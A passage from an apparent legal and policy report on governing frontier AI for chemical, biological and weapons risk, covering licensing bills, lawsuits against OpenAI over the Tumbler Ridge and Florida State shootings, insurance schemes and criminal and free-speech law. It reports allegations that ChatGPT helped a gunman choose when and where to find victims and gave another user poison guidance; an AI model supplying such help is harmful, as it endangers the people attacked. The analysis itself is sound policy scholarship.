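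That may work for audits, but a poor test does more damage when it determines whether a product can exist. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe ones. On average it would flag 0.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones each year, so more than four-fifths of refusals would be mistakes. It would also pass the dangerous model one year in five. A second, more careful test of the flagged models would remove many of the false alarms, which is another reason to screen first.

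The problem is also less severe for weapons than for AI safety in general. Nobody can yet specify a test that proves a model will always behave as intended. But Amazon has measured, with hundreds of participants, whether people plan a chemical attack better with a model than without it, although doing so is difficult and expensive. Congress could start by requiring approval on that narrow question and leave other dangers to audits until the methods improve.

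Any of these laws would face constitutional challenges. Companies could argue that requiring approval before they publish software restrains speech, and they could object to private verifiers having government power over their releases. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the second objection because only the Secretary can issue an order, and the MONITOR Act would be less exposed to it if officials made the final decision on each licence. Companies could also bring due process challenges. The Supreme Court has let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards since at least 1908, when it upheld the seizure of spoiled food. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would stretch that principle, and earlier access to a judge would make the power easier to defend.

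### If the developer does nothing

The hypothetical company described earlier has $2 billion in annual revenue, and its testers find that its model gives novices expert-level help in planning a chemical attack. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would probably count as a large developer and need a framework and an annual audit. It would need an IVO only if it had also reached the top tier's revenue total and spent $10 billion on AI development in three years.

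The company would have to follow its framework, including the department's minimum requirements, and publish its assessment by the day of release. Under the bill, a bad test result alone would not require the company to notify officials before then. If it did nothing about the result, it could still sell the model as long as its framework allowed the release; otherwise it would risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the company had committed to little in its framework, only an emergency order could stop it, and the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger.

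Hiding the result would be harder for a company in the top tier, because its IVO could find it in the company's records, report that the safeguards were inadequate and, if it judged the risk imminent, alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The company could still release the model before the IVO had finished its work.

Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval before releasing the model. Officials would learn of the finding from the application or from the verifier's tests. If the company did nothing, the model would stay off the market. Releasing it without approval would break the law immediately, even if no one was harmed. At S. 2938's minimum fine of $1 million a day, the company would lose about 18 per cent of its revenue for as long as the breach continued.

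Under licensing, the company could evade the rules in other ways. It could test badly, conceal the results or, if the rule covered only public release, keep the model for its own use. The SAFE draft deals with this better because government evaluators would run the tests themselves, before internal use as well as before release.

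## Liability: lawsuits, damages and insurance

Unlike licensing, liability needs no new statute, because courts can apply ordinary negligence and product liability law to chatbots. No such suit over a CBRN attack has become public. The closest cases concern two mass shootings, and OpenAI is the main defendant in both.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) lists the victims as her mother, her younger brother, five students and an educational assistant. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that staff debated alerting the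 police but decided against it, and that she later opened a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

The parents of a girl critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in March (Associated Press, 2026). On 29 April the law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits in the federal court for Northern California, claiming negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting. On 2 September people who had been at the shooting filed 30 more complaints, which accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). David Eby, the province's premier, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler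 Ridge lawsuits*).

British Columbia itself sued OpenAI on 21 September. Its central allegation, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), is that OpenAI's reviewers recommended referring the shooter's account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province wrote. That will be hard to prove, because a court would have to find that the police would have acted on a call in June 2025 and that their actions would have stopped her the following February.

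OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the Tumbler Ridge shooting raises questions about local policing, gun laws and schools (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court also affects damages, because Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering and seldom order large punitive damages.

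OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. A psychotherapist may have to warn the likely victim when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, but OpenAI denies that a chatbot company has the same duty. It says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

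Both sides can use those figures. They suggest that the refusals often worked, but a company could also reasonably be expected to notice a user who triggers 1,800 of them. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) points out that OpenAI's argument about duty is not a denial of what the chatbot wrote.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, so the public will soon be able to read them, except for any operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons, which she allowed the parties to withhold. The ruling is encouraging for any future CBRN case because it suggests that a lawsuit can reveal how a model behaved without disclosing the dangerous details. In early December Corley still had to decide which court should hear the cases and whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

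### The Florida lawsuits

In the other shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six. State authorities have disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information about when and where he would find the most victims, Martin reports. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, defective design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment and wrongful death. Two survivors have also sued, one in July and one in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

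The July suit focuses mainly on ChatGPT's design. Mall (2026), in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, says OpenAI's engineers could have set several features differently: ChatGPT's flattery, its personality, its memory of earlier chats and its system for sending alarming conversations to human reviewers. She alleges that the gunman could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That is a strong claim, since he had a handgun and was on a university campus. OpenAI told the Associated Press (2026) that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. It has also asked the court to dismiss a Florida suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

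Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court on 1 June. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) calls Florida the first state to sue over ChatGPT's design. In September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). An injunction is the only remedy in these cases that could prevent harm rather than compensate for it. But the judge would have no published standard for deciding whether frontier models are safe enough to develop. The lack of a published standard was also the main fault of the export order against Anthropic.

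### How a CBRN case would differ

A shooter can use a gun without a chatbot's help, so the strongest claim in a shooting case may be that the company saw the danger and told nobody. The model's technical help would matter more in a case involving CBRN weapons, because few people know how to make them. A developer whose model supplied the missing expertise would find it harder to argue that its contribution was trivial.

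Someone planning a chemical attack would probably give weaker warning signs than Van Rootselaar, who described violence to ChatGPT, because they might ask only about chemistry. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer would have no chats to review, and the victims might have none to show a jury.

More parties would also share responsibility. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* describes projects in which one company supplies the AI model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment, each knowing something the others don't. An infectious agent can also cause harm in several countries long after the original mistake, so victims may struggle to trace the cause of their losses or find the right court. The damage from the worst attacks would exceed what any developer could pay.

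### What a claimant must prove

Negligence has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and harm of a kind the law compensates. California law requires people to take reasonable care in what they do, but it does not normally require them to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The exceptions depend on a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient could create a duty to protect the patient's intended victim.

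In its motion, OpenAI treats Tumbler Ridge as a case about failing to report someone, where the special-relationship requirement helps it. But the claimants also allege that ChatGPT encouraged or assisted the shooter. That allegation concerns OpenAI's own conduct, so it doesn't require a special relationship. Victims of a chemical attack would also have a stronger claim based on the model's assistance than on a failure to report, if they had evidence of that assistance.

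To show that a developer broke its duty, a claimant has to identify what a careful developer would have done. The company's own safety framework would be useful evidence, because it records which precautions the company thought necessary. Internal test results would be even better, because a developer that measured serious uplift and released the model unchanged would find it very hard to show that it acted reasonably.

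A product liability claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Under one common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Courts disagree over whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the suit in January 2026, so it will not lead to an appeals ruling that binds other courts.

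If a CBRN claim got that far, good evidence of a safer design might resemble Amazon's before-and-after tests of radiological uplift. A failure-to-warn claim would be much less useful, because an attacker already knows that a weapon is dangerous.

Causation is the hardest element to prove. The claimant normally has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. Courts in toxic-exposure cases sometimes ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, because only then is it more likely than not to have caused a particular illness. If a model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.42, the central estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, about 30 per cent of successful attacks would have failed without it (0.42 ÷ 1.42). At 4.16, the figure from Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks, about 76 per cent would have failed. Neither study measured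 attacks, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the kind of help. The attacker's own chat records would be stronger evidence than either average.

A defendant can also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. That defence is weak when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A developer that tests for weapons misuse and publishes thresholds for it would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. This gives developers another reason to test less or keep fewer written records.

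### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network from most suits over its users' posts. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. It also may not block a claim that a company failed to warn someone. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a website for not warning her about men who used it to find victims.

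The free-speech defence is less settled. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. In the Character.AI case, the judge declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other judges disagree, the defence would probably not affect the Tumbler Ridge claims about OpenAI's decision not to call the police, because that decision was not speech.

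### Strict liability and proposals for a shield

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for all the harm it caused, and courts would not need to decide whether it had been careful enough. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain very risky even when people take reasonable care. In a negligence case, a jury can judge whether a company should have added a filter, but it will seldom find that the company should not have trained the model. Strict liability would give developers a reason to consider both decisions.

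Judges could extend the doctrine to frontier models, but they usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and millions of people use chatbots. Legislation is a more likely route. The SAFE AI Act discussion draft includes a strict-liability clause. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Canada introduced a bill in June 2026 that would hold chatbot providers liable for harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but claimants must still prove a defect.

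None of these would help the victims of a weapons attack much unless courts also accepted that the model had caused their losses. A clause on causation should state that a user's crime does not by itself excuse the developer, and it could reverse the burden of proof where the developer failed to keep the relevant chats. Developers of open-weight models cannot keep records of what people do on their own computers and would object on that ground, but this is a reason to be more careful before releasing the weights.

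Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would limit suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, provided the developer published certain information about the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published that year by Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, goes further. It proposes that licensed private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Ball worries that without this protection, judges and juries would make AI policy through lawsuits, slowly and unpredictably.

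He has a point about unpredictability. Ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the court has not even decided which country should hear the cases. But a shield would remove developers' incentive to do more than certifiers require, and nobody yet knows exactly what certifiers should require. It would be more defensible if it covered only ordinary harms and left developers liable for CBRN attacks, or if developers lost it for concealing test results.

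### Liability compared with regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, whereas regulators have to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed a company's assets, or when the company might escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely dispersed, slow to appear or hard to trace. Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.

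Developers know more about the models and governments know more about the attackers, so the question of who knows more about CBRN risk doesn't clearly favour either liability or regulation. Other considerations favour regulation much more clearly, because a pandemic could cost more than any company owns and the victims might never find out which model had helped.

The effect of limited assets is easy to calculate. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of an attack by Δp. The attack would cause harm *H*, and the developer has assets *A*. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution if

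c < Δp × min(H, A),

because it can never lose more than it has. Society gains from the precaution whenever c < Δp × H.

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets could spend $20 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of an attack by 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The attack would cause $1 trillion of harm. The precaution would save the developer an expected 0.0005 × $30 billion = $15 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer would decline it. It would save society an expected $500 million, 25 times its cost. If the attack then happened, the developer's entire assets would cover 3 per cent of the victims' losses.

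The developer would need more than $40 billion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, that threshold would double to $80 billion. Strict liability raises their chance of winning, but it does not increase the amount the company can pay.

The calculation ignores that managers may care about the victims or fear prison. Shareholders can also lose much more than a company's cash and buildings, because its market value reflects expected future profits. If investors stood to lose $500 billion, the precaution would save them an expected $250 million, and the company ought to buy it. The gap is therefore widest for smaller developers with capable models and for open-weight developers with little revenue, and it grows with the size of the attack.

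### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should penalize developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because a developer bankrupted by one could not pay the damages. When a smaller incident reveals the risk, courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary award, based on the much larger harm that the same conduct could have caused. Weil would also apply strict liability to advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance.

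In the example, the developer's private gain is $485 million too small. Suppose the precaution would also make a failed attack that causes $50 million of damage five percentage points less likely. A punitive award of $9.7 billion after each such incident would close the gap, since 0.05 × $9.7 billion = $485 million. The developer could pay that award out of its $30 billion.

The scheme depends on small incidents being common enough to spread the charge across them. If the precaution lowered the chance of a failed attack by one percentage point instead of five, the award would have to be $48.5 billion, more than the company owns. If the catastrophe came first, there would be no earlier case in which to impose the charge. The scheme may suit weapons especially badly, because a pandemic agent that fails in the laboratory might never be detected.

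US courts would probably also resist an award of that size. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution, and $9.7 billion is 194 times $50 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's award would be for harm that had not happened to anyone. A statute could give companies fair notice by setting out the formula, but it would not remove the constitutional doubt.

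Even a limited version has some value. The prospect of a $450 million award, nine times the damage, would raise the developer's expected saving from taking precautions to about $40 million, including ordinary damages. That would be enough for it to buy the $20 million precaution, but not one costing $100 million, which society should still want.

Courts would also have difficulty estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If one expert put it at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, the award would change a thousandfold depending on which one the jury believed. Regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how strict to be, as Weil could fairly reply, but they can hire specialists, see classified evidence and revise their estimates the next year.

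### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause. Suppose the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own $30 billion. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $50 million, and in a competitive market the developer's premium should fall by about that much. Added to the $15 million it already stood to save, this would bring the developer's savings to $65 million, so it would buy the precaution. Insurers can also make cover conditional on testing or security. NTI notes that such prices and conditions already encourage safer practice elsewhere.

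The main obstacle is finding an insurer willing to sell the policy. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. That is less than the harm in the example, and it must also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Many commercial policies already exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims.

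Insurers also price risk mainly from past losses, and there is no useful record of losses from AI-assisted weapons attacks. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same premium, so developers will get no discount for taking precautions. Insurance could then make them less careful, since they would have less of their own money at risk. Compulsory insurance therefore needs the same independent testing that a licensing law does. Such insurance seems workable for attacks that might cost hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars, which are far more likely than a trillion-dollar attack.

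### What nuclear power suggests

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any damages beyond it.

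Suppose six AI developers formed such a pool, each liable for up to $30 billion after an attack involving any member's model. The $20 million precaution would still save the developer that took it only $15 million, but it would also save the other five $75 million between them. The total saving of $90 million would exceed the precaution's cost, so the pool would have a financial reason to require it. The pool would need the power to inspect members and impose conditions. Reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

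Critics of Price-Anderson call the limit a subsidy, because operators do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. An AI pool with a low limit would have the same fault, and might also leave victims worse off than ordinary liability would. The nuclear comparison is also a weak argument for relying on liability, because every reactor in the pool needs a federal licence and Congress never treated the insurance as a substitute for strict regulation.

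Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a compulsory fee based on expert estimates of the catastrophic risk they create. If the fee equaled the expected harm, taking the precaution would lower it by $500 million, which would close the gap completely.

| Arrangement | What the $20 million precaution saves the developer | Main weakness |
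|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $15 million | The developer can lose only what it owns |
| Punitive damages after a smaller incident | $500 million | Courts may forbid the award, or no smaller incident may occur |
| $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $65 million | Few insurers could offer it or price it |
| Six-member pool | $15 million, plus $75 million for the other members | Members must be able to police one another |
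| Fee equal to the expected harm | $500 million | Officials must estimate the risk |

The fee looks best in the table because it charges the developer before an attack, when the developer can still pay. But it depends entirely on officials' estimate of the risk. If they can make that estimate and know which precaution is missing, they could require that precaution instead. A fee is more attractive when officials know roughly how dangerous a model is but the developer knows better how to make it safer.

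### The chemical-weapons finding under liability law

The hypothetical company knows that its model gives novices expert-level help in planning a chemical attack, but liability law requires it only to take reasonable care. The company does not have to delay the release, add a particular safeguard or report the finding to anyone.

Outsiders would probably learn of the finding only after an attack, if victims sued and a court ordered the company to hand over its records. If the company ignored the result and nobody used the model for an attack, there would be no victims to sue and the company would pay nothing. An attorney general could ask for an injunction, as Uthmeier has in Florida, but would first need some evidence of the danger.

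If an attack happened, the test result would become the most damaging document in the case. The company's testers expected an attack to kill or seriously injure 80 people. At $10 million per person, the damages would reach $800 million, or 40 per cent of the company's $2 billion annual revenue. The company might well be able to pay that, so for an attack of this size the threat of a lawsuit is a real reason to fix the model. It would be a much weaker reason if the model could help to start a pandemic.

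## Criminal law and free speech: when weapons instructions may be banned

Prosecutors do not have to wait for an attack, as victims must before they can sue. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, even if nobody builds one, provided the teacher has a guilty state of mind. That requirement helps the law withstand free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, but it also makes the law very hard to use against an AI developer.

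### Teaching and distributing weapons information

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on such instructions that year, and Congress passed a narrower version in 1999, as section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) divides the offence into its elements. They fit a human adviser much better than a developer:

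| Element | A chemist who coaches an attacker | A developer whose model gives the same coaching |
|---|---|---|
| A "person" | Yes | The company counts as a person, but the model doesn't |
| Teaches, demonstrates or distributes information | Yes | Probably, because the company's service sends the answer |
| About making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
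| Intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends one | Often provable from what the two said | Seldom, because nobody at the company may have read the chat |

Section 842(p) covers information about all or part of the process, so partial help is enough. Weapons of mass destruction include ordinary bombs and grenades as well as chemical, biological and radiation weapons. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the statute has no exclusion for public information. Someone who photocopies a library book for a bomber can be guilty, because the crime depends on the person's purpose or knowledge, not on whether the information is secret.

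A speaker who intends the information to be used for violence can be guilty even if they post it for strangers. A speaker without that intent can be guilty only if they know that the particular person receiving it plans a violent federal crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and the basic maximum fine is $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation. Jarrett Smith, a US Army soldier, received a 30-month prison sentence in 2020 for distributing bomb-making information online, some of it to an undercover FBI agent.

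The statute has gaps even where the danger is obvious. The Justice Department had suggested including some state crimes, but Congress left them out, and murder is normally a state crime. The ChatGPT user who spoke of killing their parents also mentioned the plan only after receiving the guidance on poison, so OpenAI could not have known about it when its model answered.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear offences

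Other federal laws punish work on the weapons themselves. Section 175 of title 18 forbids anyone to develop, make or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It also forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so. Section 229, on chemical weapons, covers people who knowingly help anyone. Prosecutors can use the general law on aiding and abetting against someone who helps a lone individual make biological weapons. The laws on material support for terrorism can cover training and expert advice.

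All of these offences require intent or knowledge. The Supreme Court has also interpreted section 229 as not covering ordinary local crime. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it threw out the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob and car, because Congress had not clearly meant the chemical-weapons law to cover such assaults.

Nuclear information is covered by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. It restricts data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and on producing the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. An AI model could therefore generate restricted data that no official had ever seen.

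A person who discloses restricted data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If they only had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. Of all these offences, the "reason to believe" version fits a developer best, because it does not require proof of what anyone at the company knew about a particular user.

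Criminal bans on weapons instructions are difficult to enforce. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a trial over secret information can expose more of it, so officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline instead. A prosecution over a chatbot's answer would also reveal that officials considered the answer dangerous enough to prosecute.

### What a developer knows

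A human expert who coaches an attacker usually hears the attacker's questions, notices what they avoid explaining and chooses to continue. A jury can infer from this what the expert knew. A model has no state of mind that criminal law recognises, so prosecutors would have to examine the company's, usually through what its employees knew. Employees may learn from tests that some novices could misuse the model, but the tests do not identify which user is planning an attack.

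In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack, the Supreme Court held that a platform had not aided the attack merely by knowing that terrorists were among its users. OpenAI could rely on similar reasoning in the Florida State University litigation.

A flag from automated monitoring falls far short of knowledge that a user is planning an attack. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and its monitor catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so a flagged user has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attacker. The flag is still a good reason for a person to read the chat.

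Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it (*Global-Tech v. SEB*, 2011). A general suspicion that someone is misusing the model would not be enough. The law therefore gives a company a reason to read fewer chats, because an employee who reads about a user's plan and lets the model keep helping gives prosecutors evidence of knowledge that they would otherwise lack.

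Florida has expanded its investigation of OpenAI to consider possible criminal charges, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). The state's attorney general also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). A new offence could require something easier to prove than knowledge of a particular user's plan, such as recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. But the knowledge requirement is much of what protects existing law from a free-speech challenge.

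### When advice loses its protection

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a filmed rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A model's general discussion of political violence or technical advice for a project lasting months would seldom meet that test.

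Courts apply a different standard to people who help with a specific crime. The Congressional Research Service lists convictions that survived free-speech challenges, including some for giving instructions on making illegal drugs or teaching a group to build bombs for an expected civil disorder. These cases suggest that step-by-step help for a user with a known plan has little free-speech protection, even if the attack is months away.

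*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) extended this reasoning to a publisher. A contract killer had murdered three people in Maryland using instructions from *Hit Man*, a murder manual sold by Paladin Press, and the victims' relatives sued. For its legal argument, Paladin conceded that it intended to assist criminals and knew they would use the book. The federal appeals court let the case go ahead, and Paladin later settled and stopped selling the manual.

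The decision would create a serious risk of liability for anyone who trained a model on weapons instructions and advertised it to would-be attackers. It is much less useful against a general-purpose developer, which would never make Paladin's concession and can point to millions of lawful users. The court distinguished intending to help criminals from merely foreseeing that some readers might misuse a text. An alarming test result proves that the developer foresaw misuse, which matters a great deal in a negligence case but is not enough for this kind of liability.

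### Stopping publication in advance

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that a court may block publication only if it threatens direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

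The main exception is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which a journalist had written without access to classified files. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another newspaper published a letter with similar information. The magazine then printed its article.

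The judge was reasoning about what AI policy now calls uplift. His ruling also suggests that an original synthesis can be dangerous even when much of its material is public, and many of a model's answers are syntheses of this kind. But the ruling is weak authority because it binds no other court, no appeals court reviewed it, and it concerned the most destructive weapon ever built. The case also shows that an injunction can do little once somebody else publishes the information, a problem that applies equally to downloaded model weights.

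### Code, guns and model weights

Software can be read as text and run as a tool, so courts have struggled to decide how far free speech protects it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules treated it as a weapon that needed a licence. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the version programmers write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled.

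Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers discuss algorithms with one another, but nobody can read billions of parameters as an argument. The distinction is sensible, but *Bernstein* supports it less than they suggest. They read the panel as denying protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, but the panel did not decide that question.

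The litigation over printable guns involved a more dangerous kind of file. In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted plans for a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department, citing its export rules, told the company to remove the plans. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend those rules during the company's lawsuit, because releasing the files could permanently harm national security. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

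The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states persuaded another court to block the deal. Responsibility for most gun files moved to the Commerce Department in 2020. The case is the nearest precedent for open weights, because gun files and weights are both functional files that nobody can recall once they are published. It suggests that judges may keep a restriction in place while they consider the free-speech question, and it shows that a change of administration can end a restriction before they decide.

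### Export rules and published information

Export law covered the gun files because they were technical information. The State Department controls exports of technical data about military items, and the Commerce Department controls exports of technology for civilian items with military uses, including some biological and chemical equipment.

Both departments exclude published information, such as the contents of books, libraries and open websites, from their rules. Commerce also excludes most basic research that scientists are free to publish. These exclusions protect ordinary science and reduce the risk of a free-speech challenge, but they are hard to apply to a chatbot. Although the rules do not cover an answer that repeats a textbook, one that solves an unpublished problem might be controlled technology. The developer would have to recognise this and know the user's nationality before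 sending the answer.

Perversely, the exclusion also means a company that would need a licence to send technology privately to one foreign customer may need none to post it for everybody. Commerce closed that loophole for guns in 2020 by continuing to control posted files that are ready to run on a 3D printer or similar machine. It could write a comparable exception for the weights of models with dangerous abilities. The June order against Anthropic did not address this question because the company had not published its weights.

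A separate Commerce rule bars Americans from providing services that they know may assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world. It can apply even if the underlying information is public.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects a model's output, and lower courts have not settled the question. The speaker could be the developer, the user or the model, and the person reading the answer may have rights too.

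The model itself has the weakest claim to free-speech protection. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat it as a speaker, since the Supreme Court protected corporate speech on the ground that corporations are associations of people. The developer's claim depends on how much human choice goes into an answer. The EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that chatbots can reflect the expressive choices of both their creators and their users. But a developer that claims its model's dangerous advice as its own expression will find it harder to convince a jury that it did not know what the model would write.

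Readers' rights are a firmer basis for protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign senders may have had no First Amendment rights. By the same logic, a biologist may have a right to receive a model's explanation of a virus even if nobody counts as its speaker.

The rulings so far are tentative. The judge in the Character.AI case declined to treat chatbot output as speech at that early stage but let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to MTSU, a Tennessee university that runs a First Amendment website. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts her decision with a Georgia state ruling that suggested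 such output could be expressive.

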